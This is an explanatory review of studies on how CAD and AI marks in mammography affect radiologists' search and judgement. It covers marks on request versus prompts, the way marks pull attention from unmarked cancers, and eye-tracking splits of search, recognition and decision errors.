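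Other results suggest that judgement mattered more than search. The weighted average cannot add a cancer that the reader did not report, yet it raised the readers' average by 7.8 points, close to the 9.7 points for marks on request. Readers also spent about the same time on each examination with marks (85.9 seconds) as without them (84.7 seconds), though the radiologists among them took nearly three seconds longer with marks.

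The readers who uncovered the most regions did not gain the most, which suggests that clicking did not work mainly as a search. Across the nine readers, the correlation between regions uncovered and improvement is only 0.09. The non-radiologist with the largest gain, from 18.3% to 41.9%, uncovered just 196 regions. There is no sign of a strong relationship, though nine readers are too few to rule out a moderate one.

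One cancer that the researchers used as an example fits the same pattern. Seven of the nine readers located it in both sessions but gave it a much higher score when they could consult the software. One reader located it only when marks were available, and another gave it a slightly lower score.

Better judgement could therefore explain most of the average gain. The non-radiologists' gain is harder to explain, because it was about six points larger than the formula would have given them. They may have weighed the software's scores more skilfully than a fixed formula can, or found extra cancers by clicking.

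### Marks on request compared with prompts

The 2010 experiment did not include prompts. Samulski and colleagues pointed to an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which prompts did not significantly improve the performance of readers with little training, but comparing separate experiments is risky.

Hupse and colleagues tested both displays on the same readers in 2013. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice. Screening had detected a cancerous mass in 63 of these and missed one in 17. Another 20 had led to false alarms, and 100 were normal. In the prompted reading, readers recorded their findings, turned on the prompts and then recorded any changes. In the other reading, they could click to see marks as they read.

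The researchers measured the area under the LROC curve over the range in which readers recall up to 20% of normal cases. The raw area over that range cannot exceed 0.2, so the published figures must have been rescaled to a maximum of 1. On that scale, readers scored 0.57 unaided, which means they correctly located an average of 57% of cancers across the range. They scored 0.62 with marks on request, while prompts made no difference.

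In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) describes this as a direct comparison of the two displays. The design allowed that comparison, but the reported p-value of 0.009 is for marks on request against unaided reading. The abstract gives no test of marks on request against prompts and concludes only that marks on request "may be more effective". Finding a significant gain with one display but not the other does not prove that the displays differ. However, prompts left the average unchanged, so the difference between marks on request and prompts was about as large as the significant difference between marks on request and unaided reading.

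The unaided scores may also have been too low, because they came from the prompted reading, in which readers knew they would see the software's marks afterwards. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of an image on their first look when they expected marks than when they had no software. If Hupse's readers did the same, part of the apparent benefit of marks on request came from a more careful search.

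The displays differed in content as well as timing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the prompts were outlines without scores, while each mark shown on request came with a score. Readers may have benefited from the scores rather than from having to ask for them. Testing prompts that included scores would have separated the two explanations.

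AuntMinnieEurope also reports a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) with prompts and 91% (73 of 80) with marks on request. It attributes these figures to the readers, but the average of 12 readers would rarely be a whole number of cancers. The figures may instead show how many cancers the software marked at the threshold chosen for each display. If so, the on-request display had marks on six more cancers, which would give it another advantage unrelated to clicking.

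Hupse and colleagues suggested that the software helped when its scores differed from the readers' own impressions. The two usually matched, but when they did not, readers looked more carefully at that area, which may have led to better decisions.

Disagreements might have less influence in real screening, where cancer is rare and radiologists may consult the software less often. A third of the examinations in the 2010 experiment and 40% of those in the 2013 experiment contained cancer. In Kunar's laboratory test, where 10% of images contained a target, students asked for the marks on 34% of trials.

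### How the design changed in later products

Both experiments tested software that predates current AI. The program in the 2013 study was trained on 11,793 digitised film mammograms, while the developers of Transpara, a current product from the Nijmegen company ScreenPoint Medical, used more than a million images. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Mordang and colleagues (2018) studied decision support again, this time with a deep-learning system, in *Can radiologists improve their breast cancer detection in mammography*. They attributed older software's disappointing record mainly to its low specificity.

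By then, the Nijmegen group treated the two kinds of help as separate functions. In *Towards an independent observer of screening mammograms*, Mordang (2018) calls them detection support, in which the reader displays the marks to check for oversights, and decision support, in which a mark appears only when the reader asks about a region. A workstation can offer both. Samulski and colleagues had already proposed that, after the radiologist finished reading, the software should show prompts for the most suspicious regions the radiologist had not clicked.

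In *Detection of breast cancer with mammography*, Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues (2019) had radiologists read 240 women's screening examinations with and without Transpara, an AI system. They justified the test partly by citing earlier evidence that decision support helps radiologists more than prompts do with soft-tissue lesions. They presented this as an established result, which was a firmer claim than Hupse and colleagues had made.

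According to RSNA (2025), previous research shows that AI decision support increases sensitivity without lengthening reading time. But comparing a complete AI system with no AI can't show how much of the benefit comes from letting radiologists ask about particular places, because the software's accuracy, its visible marks and its score for the whole examination could also contribute.

Transpara kept the region scores but relies less on hiding the marks. The version tested in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* marked the most suspicious findings and scored them from 1 to 100. It also scored the whole examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of screening mammograms at each level. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* still calls the region score "interactive decision support". In that study, the software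 marked at most two lesions per breast and gave no exact number for lesions that scored 42 or lower. With so few marks, there is less reason to hide them than there was in 2010, when the software produced an average of two false marks per image.

A later version, used in German screening in 2023 and 2024, also highlights suspicious regions and scores them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a region score of 60 or more puts the whole examination in the highest risk category. A single region can therefore influence the reader's view of the examination before she asks the software about any part of the scan.

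*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes another screening programme, in which ten radiologists used Transpara for a year from March 2021. They viewed the AI's findings while reading each examination and made the final recall decision themselves.

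## The case that marks draw attention away from unmarked cancers

Marks may change how a radiologist searches the whole image, including the unmarked parts. If the marks take up her time or make her feel the search is finished, she may miss an unmarked cancer she would have found without the software. Adding the cancers the software marks to the cancers she finds alone would then overestimate how many the two find together.

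Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested this idea in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). They used letters instead of lesions so they could control which targets had marks.

### Finding a letter in noise

The 47 observers had no medical training. They searched for a letter T among Ls in images with visual noise, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Simulated software marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

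The researchers used two tasks. In one, the T was hard to find, and a mark helped mainly by showing where it might be. In the other, the T was hard to identify, and a mark helped mainly by suggesting that a letter was a T rather than an L.

In the hard-to-find task, observers without marks reported 81% of the targets. Observers with marks reported 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. There were also more unmarked targets that they never looked at directly. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, they spent much more time on marked areas and less time searching elsewhere.

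In the hard-to-identify task, marks had no significant effect on how many unmarked targets people found. This is probably because observers had to inspect each letter closely to identify it, so a mark on one letter was unlikely to make them skip the others.

The contrast suggests that marks cause more search errors than decision errors at unmarked places. In breast imaging, the hard-to-find task most resembles looking for a microcalcification in a DBT stack, and the hard-to-identify task most resembles judging a mass. If the comparison holds, boxes do the most harm with the kind of lesion they also help most to detect. In the phantom experiment by Klein and colleagues, boxes helped most with small targets in stacks but also reduced coverage there. Marks might still do some harm when targets are hard to identify, because an experiment with 47 observers across two tasks could easily miss a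 small effect.

### How many targets the software has to mark

In the hard-to-find task, total sensitivity with marks was

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56% = 86.75%

This is about 6 points better than the 81% that observers found without marks. If marks had not affected the rest of the search, observers would still have found 81% of the unmarked targets, and the total would have been 93%. The extra misses on unmarked targets cancelled just over half of this potential gain. Drew was more pessimistic, telling AuntMinnie that the benefit and the harm were "roughly balanced" and that the marks gave no net benefit. The calculation above leaves out false alarms, which may explain some of the difference.

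Less sensitive software could make observers worse overall. If m is the share of targets the software marks, and observers keep finding 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones, they break even when

97m + 56(1 − m) = 81

m = (81 − 56) / (97 − 56) = 0.61

The software therefore has to mark about 61% of targets before total sensitivity improves. This threshold depends heavily on how often people accept correct marks. These observers accepted almost all of them, but radiologists have often dismissed marks on real cancers. If readers reported only 85% of marked targets and the other two rates stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 86%.

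The rates are also unlikely to stay fixed, because people learn how far they can trust the marks. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, analysed results from 163 people, most of them recruited online, who looked for a T among Ls on noise designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. A second group saw a red circle that was on the T in 75% of the images that had one, and for a third group this figure was only 25%. When the circle wasn't on a T, it was on an L. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the circles were.

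People with reliable circles found only 42% of the targets that were not circled. People with unreliable circles found 62%, almost the same as the 63% for people with no circles. People with reliable circles found 89% of circled targets, and people with unreliable circles found 84%.

These results show that a break-even calculation can be badly wrong. When circles marked 25% of targets, total sensitivity was 67%, not significantly different from the unaided 63%. A calculation based only on tests of the reliable circles would have predicted about 54%. Participants seem to have noticed that the circles were poor and kept searching.

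With good software, the same adaptation could make readers more likely to miss each unmarked cancer. A reader who has seen the software mark nearly every cancer has less reason to search the rest of the image, so she may find even fewer than 56% of the unmarked ones. Total sensitivity could still rise. If readers reported 97% of marked targets and none of the unmarked ones, software that marked more than 84% of targets would improve on the unaided 81%. But some women whose cancers a radiologist would have found without the software would go undiagnosed.

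Every image in the experiment that had a target also had a circle, so whenever the target was unmarked, a circle around an L could draw attention away from it. The 42% might not apply to images with no marks.

### When targets are rare

In earlier research on this effect, half of the images contained a target. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) compared that rate with 10%, which is still far above the prevalence in breast screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, the researchers made 384 images containing pairs of lines. A pair was a target only if the lines met perfectly to form a T, and the distractors included Ls and imperfect Ts. Thirty students searched images at each prevalence, with and without marks.

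At both prevalence rates, students were much less likely to report a target if the software had missed it. The effect was larger when only 10% of images contained a target.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, used an even lower prevalence, 2%, and real mammograms. They pasted images of cancers into normal mammograms and trained people with no medical background to find them. Each experiment had 24 participants. In two experiments, participants looked for a single cancer they had seen beforehand. In two others, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign.

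When participants had software, a red box surrounded 60% of the cancers. Another 20% were on images where the box was in the wrong place, and the last 20% were on images with no box. The table shows the percentage of cancers that participants missed when 2% of images contained a cancer. The bottom row is a weighted average of the three rows above it.

| | One known cancer | Several kinds of mass |
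|---|---|---|
| No software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers, with software | 11.5% | 9.9% |

When participants with software were looking for one known cancer, they missed 25.8% of the cancers on images with no box, significantly more than the 10.2% missed by the group that never had software. These extra misses outweighed the benefit of the boxes, so participants with software missed slightly more cancers in total than those without it.

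Participants did better when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. Even a misplaced box was a reason to look carefully at the image. At 2% prevalence, boxes appeared on 80 of the 100 images with a cancer and 1,170 of the 4,900 without one. Cancer was therefore present in 6.4% of images with a box and 0.5% of images without one. Participants had good reason to spend less effort on images without boxes, even though this made them miss more cancers there.

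Part of the difference between the groups may have come from the length of the task. At 2% prevalence, participants with software searched 5,000 images over five sessions, while those without it searched 1,000. The group with software also reported a cancer on 2.0% of normal images that had no box, compared with 0.2% for the other group. Participants with software should have raised fewer false alarms if they were only searching less or demanding more evidence, so they may have been tired or bored.

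The results for several kinds of mass are harder to interpret. On unboxed images, participants with software missed slightly fewer cancers than those without it (16.3% versus 20.0%), so there is no sign of the same harm. But they also reported a mass on 32% of the unboxed normal images, compared with 13% in the group without software. They were more willing to report a mass on any image, which could have hidden a decline in their ability to tell cancers from normal tissue. The boxes halved the total share of missed cancers but led to many more false alarms.

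### Hiding the marks until someone asks

Drew and colleagues repeated their experiment with 31 new participants and a display that showed the software's finding only after they had selected a place. This time, participants were no worse at finding targets that the software had missed. The software provided a small but significant benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common.

The result supports the Nijmegen group's design, more for its effect on search than for any improvement in judgement. The reader sees no marks until she asks for them, so no marks pull her eyes away from the rest of the image while she is searching. She also can't take the absence of a mark as a sign that a place is harmless.

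But Kunar points out that Drew and colleagues compared each display only with having no software, not with the other display. Her own experiments compared displays directly, using 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of them with a cancer. In one experiment, participants either saw any boxes from the start or gave an answer first and then chose whether to reveal them. With the choice, they missed more cancers (32% vs. 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% vs. 30%). Most of the extra misses were on cancers the software had boxed, because participants usually didn't ask to see the boxes. The two displays did not differ significantly on cancers with no box.

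Kunar's participants could request the software's output for the whole image after answering, while participants in the study by Drew and colleagues could request it for one place during the search. Drew and colleagues also awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to consult the software more often.

In her other experiment, Kunar compared boxes shown from the start with boxes that always appeared after participants had given a first answer. Participants missed fewer cancers when the boxes came later (21%, compared with 29%), with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. As before, delaying the boxes made no significant difference for cancers with no box. Neither experiment tested participants without the software, so neither can show how many of those cancers they would have found on their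 own.

### A shorter search or a stricter standard

Marks could cause people to miss unmarked targets in two ways. People might stop searching sooner or skip parts of the image, and so never look at the target. Or they might look at it but require stronger evidence before reporting it, because they expect the software to have marked anything important. Drew and colleagues suggested this second explanation in 2020, writing that participants might "adopt a more conservative criterion for any item that was not marked".

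Eye tracking can distinguish these explanations, but the share of targets reported cannot. In an invented example based on the 2012 results, observers without marks look at 90 of 100 targets and report 81 of those 90. With marks, they report only 56 of 100 similar targets that the software missed. If they searched less but kept the same standard for reporting, they should look at about 62 targets and still report 90% of those. If they searched as before but used a stricter standard, they should look at 90 targets and report about 62% of those. The extra misses would be search errors in the first case and mostly decision errors in the second.

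The 2012 eye-tracking results support a shorter search as the explanation for missed targets, at least when targets are hard to find. But people may sometimes fail to look at a target even when they haven't stopped early. They may notice a faint patch in peripheral vision and decide not to look at it because the software hasn't marked it. An eye tracker would record this as a search error, even though the cause was a stricter standard for deciding what to look at.

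Response times are some further evidence of a shorter search. In the experiments with one known cancer, participants without software took an average of 0.93 seconds to dismiss a normal mammogram, while those with software took 0.67 seconds when there was no box. However, Moher and colleagues note that in earlier work by Drew, people looked at less of the display but did not respond faster, perhaps because checking several marks took up the time they saved.

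Search errors and decision errors are both more likely when targets are rare. Kunar and colleagues describe earlier research in which most misses of rare targets happened because people stopped searching before they had looked at the target. Other studies found that people also become less willing to say that a target is present. Cancers are rare in screening, so even before the software has any effect, a reader may be searching less and requiring more evidence to report a cancer.

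There is also evidence that marks affect judgement. In the experiment with several kinds of mass, participants who reported a mass then had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They correctly identified 74% of the cancers they had found on images with no box, but only 60% when a box was somewhere else on the image. These participants had noticed something, so a shorter search can't explain why they called it benign. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found the same tendency. People may have assumed the software would have put its box on a real cancer.

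Kunar and Watson also tried to reduce this reliance with instructions. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss cancers had no effect. They then told some participants to ignore the boxes because they were often wrong, and told others to use them. When half of the images contained a cancer, those told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers outside misplaced boxes. When only 10% of the images contained one, this instruction reduced false alarms but not misses. Participants could not ignore the boxes completely even when told to, which suggests that a bright red outline attracts some attention whatever the reader thinks of it.

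But people can rely too much on software even without a box. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a message beside the mammogram saying that a cancer might be present. People still made more errors when the software was wrong. The message didn't cover any tissue or point to any part of the image, so it could not have drawn their eyes to the wrong place. It could still have influenced how long they searched or how much evidence they wanted.

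Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, found that non-experts covered less of an image on an unaided first search when they expected marks afterwards. Showing marks only after an unaided reading therefore does not guarantee that the first reading is as thorough as it would be without software.

### Whether the results apply to radiologists

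Students looking for letters are a poor substitute for radiologists, who have years of training, know which parts of the breast need the most attention and face serious consequences if they miss a cancer. Kunar and colleagues accept that this experience might protect radiologists from the effect. Moher and colleagues defend artificial images because researchers can control how visible each target is and how often it appears. They also argue that radiologists use the same "human search engine" as everyone else.

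Their argument is more convincing about the limits of vision than about how much radiologists trust the marks. That trust depends on what radiologists have learned about the software, and Moher's own results show how much this matters. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false marks may behave more like the people in Moher's study who were shown unreliable circles and kept searching.

But she would have few chances to learn from the software's misses. If 9 in 1,000 women had cancer and the software missed the same share of cancers as the Nijmegen program did in its test (7 of 40), fewer than two in 1,000 examinations would contain an unmarked cancer. If she overlooked one, she might not find out for years. In the laboratory, unmarked targets appeared regularly, and Kunar warned her participants that they would.

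The simulated software also differed from real products. Kunar and colleagues placed false boxes at random, often on tissue that looked entirely normal. Real software marks places that look suspicious, which may take longer to dismiss and leave less time for the rest of the image. They also chose at random which cancers to leave unmarked, and made sure that every cancer was easy to recognise once someone looked at it. A cancer that real software misses may be faint, and a radiologist might have missed it even without the software. A fair test on patients' scans therefore has to compare how often radiologists find the same unmarked cancers with and without the software.

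Some evidence from another kind of scan also complicates the idea that marks shorten the search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of people reading CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. Marks drew their attention to polyps sooner, but they spent longer on each scan. They could have used the extra time to check marks and still spent less time on unmarked areas, so total reading time is not a good measure of how thoroughly someone has searched.

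Researchers have since tested whether professional mammogram readers are also misled when AI is wrong, but there is less data on where they look. In chest radiography, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that many studies have measured accuracy and reading time with CAD software, but few have measured how its display changes the way readers search.

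## How many missed cancers were never looked at

The choice between boxes and marks on request depends partly on how common each kind of miss is. In the main eye-tracking studies of mammography, readers never fixated on or near roughly a quarter to a third of the cancers they missed. This estimate comes from a few experiments and varies with the rules researchers use to classify misses.

### The early figures

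In the 1978 chest X-ray study, 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Elizabeth Krupinski published similar figures for mammograms in 1996. *Influence of experience on scanning strategies in mammography*, her conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, describes tracking the eyes of three staff mammographers and three residents as they searched for masses and microcalcifications. According to Wolfe and colleagues, search, recognition and decision errors made up 25%, 25% and 50% of the experts' misses, and 29%, 42% and 29% of the less experienced readers' misses.

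The three experts missed only eight of 75 lesions between them, so their percentages stand for two, two and four lesions. Even if the eight misses were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of search errors would run from about 3% to 65%.

Wolfe and colleagues also cite an older analysis in which 43% of missed cancers had been "overlooked", which they presume were search errors. But a reader can also overlook a cancer by glancing at it without recognising it. Search and recognition errors together made up half of the misses by Krupinski's experts, so the 43% may well include both kinds of error. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, which cites the same two studies, attributes 24% to 36% of misses in mammography to readers not searching the area with the lesion.

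### Seventeen readers and 80 mammograms

Wolfe and colleagues collected a much larger set of misses. They recruited 24 readers at a radiology conference in 2019 and obtained usable eye recordings from 17. Six of the 17 specialised in mammography and seven were residents. Each reader saw 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a cancerous mass. Each mammogram showed one breast from one angle. Readers clicked on the mass, or on a "next" button if they thought the breast was normal.

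The readers clicked on the right place for only about 60% of the masses, leaving roughly 400 misses. On average, 34% of these were search errors, 27% recognition errors and 39% decision errors. Specialists and residents did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, although a comparison of 13 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Accuracy and speed depended more on the image. Among images with a mass, those that took longer to read were read less accurately (r = −0.82 between response time and accuracy), but slow readers were about as accurate as quick ones.

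The 34% figure is probably too high, because any click ended the trial. Suppose a reader notices a dense patch behind the nipple and clicks on it before she has looked at the upper part of the breast, where the real mass is. The next mammogram appears, and the researchers record a search error. In a clinic, she would have noted the patch and kept looking.

When readers missed a cancer and clicked on a wrong place, 40% of the misses were search errors and 31% were decision errors. When they pressed "next" instead, 25% were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 50% decision errors, the same proportions as for Krupinski's experts. These averages imply that readers clicked on a wrong place in about three in five misses.

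The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one for a clinic, since it leaves out every case where something else caught the reader's attention. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are more likely to miss another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews this effect. In most of these misses in radiology, however, the reader had fixated the missed abnormality. In one chest X-ray study in the review, readers had fixated about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. This suggests that the one-click rule produced many of the extra search errors.

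Readers in the experiment also saw only one view of the breast and no earlier mammograms. A radiologist with the usual four images has two chances to notice each mass, which might make search errors rarer. But these readers knew they were looking for a single mass and that most images contained one.

The Nijmegen group's upper limit of 12.2% for overlooked cancers is a share of all the cancers the software marked, including those the readers found. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, search errors made up 34% of the missed masses only. Readers missed about 40% of the masses, so they never looked at about 14% of all the masses. The two results are compatible, even though one appears to support marks on request and the other boxes.

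### Ultrasound

Decision errors were far more common in automated breast ultrasound. In *What eye tracking can tell us*, Wolfe, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of 11 radiologists and a sonographer, who specializes in performing ultrasound scans. Each had 20 minutes to read as many scans as they could. Together they completed 102 readings of 18 scans and missed 20 of the 58 positive findings. Seventeen misses were decision errors, two were search errors and one was a recognition error.

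In a typical decision error, the reader saw something suspicious in the coronal images, which show the breast in layers from the nipple to the chest wall. The reader then checked the same place in a second set of images, taken across the breast, and decided it was benign. Masses in the coronal images often appear as round black spots that even relative novices can find. Interpreting the spots is harder, and readers may have had less practice with this fairly new type of scan.

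If the readers had made no search errors and judged those two findings correctly, they would have reported 40 of the 58 findings instead of 38. Correcting all the decision errors would have raised the total to 55. Wolfe and colleagues doubt that anyone could correct them all, because some images are ambiguous, but suggest that training or AI might help.

The sample was small, and two readers accounted for nine of the 20 misses. Some decision errors may also have come from how readers understood the question. Ten of the readers had to say whether each scan was abnormal, and the researchers counted fibroadenomas (benign lumps) as abnormal. A reader who correctly recognised a fibroadenoma as harmless and gave the scan a low score would have been counted as missing it. The researchers later asked about cancer instead because readers had interpreted "abnormal" in different ways.

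The table compares the splits. The number of misses for the 2021 mammogram experiment is an estimate from its average results.

| Readings | Misses | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1978 | – | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Mammograms, 1996, experts | 8 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms, 1996, less experienced readers | – | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Mammograms, 2021, all misses | about 400 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
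| Mammograms, 2021, no click elsewhere | about 160 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Automated ultrasound, 2022 | 20 | 10% | 5% | 85% |

The split differs again in DBT. Williams and Drew report that search and recognition errors were equally common for microcalcifications, but recognition errors were the main type for masses.

### How the assumed field of view changes the split

Studies differ in how close a reader's gaze must come to a lesion for the lesion to count as fixated. Wolfe and colleagues generally used 1.5 degrees and Klein and colleagues used 2.5, while Brunyé and colleagues give 2.8 degrees for the early chest X-ray work. A circle with a 2.8-degree radius has about three and a half times the area of one with a 1.5-degree radius.

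In an invented example, a reader's eyes stop for 300 ms at a point 1 degree from the centre of a small mass and for another 300 ms at a point 2 degrees away. They never come closer, and the reader doesn't report the mass. With a cut-off of 480 ms, the same recording can produce all three kinds of error:

| Radius around the mass | Dwell time counted | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 0 ms | Search error |
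| 1.5 degrees | 300 ms | Recognition error |
| 2.5 degrees | 600 ms | Decision error |

A wider circle can only add fixations to the count, so it reclassifies some search errors as recognition or decision errors and some recognition errors as decision errors, never the reverse. A researcher who assumes a wide field of view will therefore find more support for helping readers with judgement, and less for marking locations with boxes, than one who assumes a narrow field.

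A circle also treats everything inside it as equally visible, which is unrealistic. For their coverage calculations, Wolfe and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a reader would process a place during a fixation at a given distance from it. The probability was about 0.25 at the point of gaze and fell to 0.05 some 10 degrees away. To combine several fixations, they used the formula

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

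where each p is the probability for one fixation. Two fixations with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The formula treats fixations as independent, which the researchers consider an oversimplification.

By this measure, readers who pressed "next" on a mammogram with a mass had covered about as much of the image as they did on normal mammograms. Coverage was also about the same for search, recognition and decision errors. These patterns held when the researchers replaced their estimate with a circle of 2 or 5 degrees, although coverage was much lower with the 2-degree circle.

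When these readers made search errors, they looked at as much of the breast as usual, but at the wrong parts, so they do not seem to have given up early. A mark on the right part might therefore help more than telling them to search for longer. In real screening, where cancer is rare, more search errors could come from stopping too soon.

### Why one dwell time does not suit every lesion

The boundary between recognition and decision errors is also uncertain. Wolfe and colleagues set it at 480 ms of looking time for mammograms, while the ultrasound study used one second. The one-second cut-off comes from earlier breast research, and Wolfe and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary". A reader who looks at a mass for 700 ms and doesn't report it has made a decision error under the 480 ms cut-off but a recognition error under the one-second cut-off.

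Adamo and colleagues argue that any single cut-off may misclassify misses because abnormalities differ in how long they take to recognise. A reader might identify a bright calcification in a fraction of a second but need much longer to separate a faint mass from the dense tissue around it. If she looks away from the mass after 800 ms, she may never have recognised it as a distinct object, let alone decided it was benign.

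Gaze times on missed abnormalities can be much longer in chest X-rays. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors*, tracked four radiologists searching for lung nodules. The radiologists had fixated every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, and had spent more than a second on 65% of them. The missed nodules were about as conspicuous as the ones readers found, judging by their size, contrast and sharpness. Manning and colleagues concluded that most of the errors were failures of interpretation, though they thought microcalcifications might be different because they look less like normal tissue. Berbaum, in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, reports average gaze times of more than seven seconds on missed chest abnormalities.

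A radiologist might look at an abnormality for even seven seconds without considering it. They may keep returning to the area because its texture is confusing, or look at one structure while thinking about the one next to it.

Asking readers is one way to find out whether they made a conscious judgement. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe aloud what they were attending to as they read 58 chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that this method found fewer decision errors than a dwell-time cut-off, and that its results suggested readers had more often failed to recognise the abnormality. However, talking also made readers less likely to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, so their commentary may not reflect how they read in silence.

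If the same is true of mammograms, a 50% share of decision errors overstates how often readers consciously dismiss a cancer. Some of those errors would be recognition errors instead, but the share of search errors would stay the same because readers would still have looked at the cancers.

Estimates of how many missed cancers were never looked at depend heavily on definitions. Gandomkar and Mello-Thoms (2019), in *Visual search in breast imaging*, conclude that 70% of missed lesions on mammograms attract radiologists' visual attention. Nodine, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2001), in *Blinded review of retrospectively visible unreported breast cancers*, found that 70% of cancers missed in practice did not attract prolonged attention.

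The second figure comes from an experiment in which four experienced mammographers read 40 cases, including 20 with a cancer that the original reader had missed. A cancer counted as attracting "prolonged" attention only if they looked at it for at least one second during an initial viewing, before they could zoom in. Half of the cancers that the original readers had detected also didn't meet this threshold, so the figure can't be used to estimate the share of search errors.

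### Looking close to a mass without finding it

The classification is based on the idea that a reader will notice a lesion once it falls inside her useful field of view. Wolfe and colleagues tested this by tracking where readers looked next after their eyes stopped near a mass they had not yet fixated. Even when the mass was 2 degrees away, the next saccade went to it only about 30% of the time.

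The reader might have needed more time, so the analysis also covered the next three saccades. When readers were looking 2 to 3 degrees from a mass they eventually found, the chance that at least one of the three would land on it was still only about 60%. Staying longer at the nearby point didn't help, and may have made a move to the mass less likely.

When the researchers repeated the calculation with locations taken from masses in other mammograms, readers looked at these much less often, so their eye movements were not random. Readers seem to pick up some of what is near the point of gaze and then move on without examining the rest.

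This makes the difference between search and recognition errors less clear. One reader's eyes might stop 2 degrees from a mass, while another's might land on it for 200 ms. Both could miss it because their attention was on something else, even though only one made a search error. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that many misses result from failures of attention and that looking in the right place is not enough.

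### What a perfect location cue could recover

The share of each error type roughly limits how much boxes can help. If 20 missed cancers divided as they did for Krupinski's experts, 5 would be search errors, 5 recognition errors and 10 decision errors. Suppose software puts a box on all 20 cancers and on nothing else, and the reader always looks at every box.

If the AI's box helps only by drawing the radiologist's eyes to the cancer, it can recover at most the 5 search errors, or 25% of the 20 misses. If it also helps her recognise cancers she glanced at and passed over, it can recover up to 10. She examined the other 10 and decided not to report them, so she needs help with judgement on those.

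The box would probably recover fewer than 10 cancers, because the radiologist may look carefully at a boxed cancer and still judge it harmless. The results from Wolfe and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how often this would happen. Of every 100 masses, their readers reported about 60 and made decision errors on about 16. If they recognised all 76 as possible masses, they reported 79% of the masses they recognised. At that rate, the box would recover about 8 of the 10 search and recognition errors, and the other 2 would become decision errors. With the 10 original decision errors, 12 of the 20 cancers would still go unreported.

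The cancers that readers miss in practice may be harder to judge than this. When the mammographers in the experiment by Nodine and colleagues could zoom in and study each case, their AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.88 for cancers that the original readers had detected, but only from 0.60 to 0.68 for cancers that those readers had missed.

The limit also depends on the kind of scan. Based on the ultrasound results, a box could recover at most 3 of the 20 misses without changing the reader's judgement. Based on the split for all misses in the 2021 mammogram experiment, it could recover at most about 12, though some of the search errors in that experiment came from the one-click rule.

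A box can correct a recognition error by giving the reader a reason to look again. If she first looked at a mass for only 250 ms, she may now spend another second checking its edges. This probably works best for lesions that are easy to identify, like the small targets in Klein and colleagues' phantom experiment.

A second look can sometimes correct a decision error too. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists were shown the places on a chest X-ray where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports an improvement of 16%. The feedback was based only on the radiologists' own eye movements, so it added no information about whether a place was suspicious. Wu and Wolfe note that showing people where they had looked did not help much in other tasks.

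A CAD box adds some information, because it means the software scored that place above its threshold. That may be enough to change the decision of a radiologist who is close to recalling the woman.

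## What happened to each error type when radiologists used current AI

In an experiment by Gommers and colleagues, 12 Dutch screening radiologists read the same 150 mammography examinations with and without an AI system, Transpara 2.1.0, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Together, they missed a cancer 165 times without AI and 115 times with it. Search errors and recognition errors each fell by about half, and decision errors fell by about a seventh, although the difference between these reductions could be due to chance. About seven in ten of the misses with AI were decision errors.

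### The display and the reading sessions

The screen showed the examination's risk category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high) from the start but hid the marks until the radiologist pressed a button, which displayed them all at once with their scores. Unlike a click in the older Nijmegen workstation, pressing this button could reveal a cancer in a part of the breast the radiologist had never considered. The marks could therefore correct search errors as well as inform judgement.

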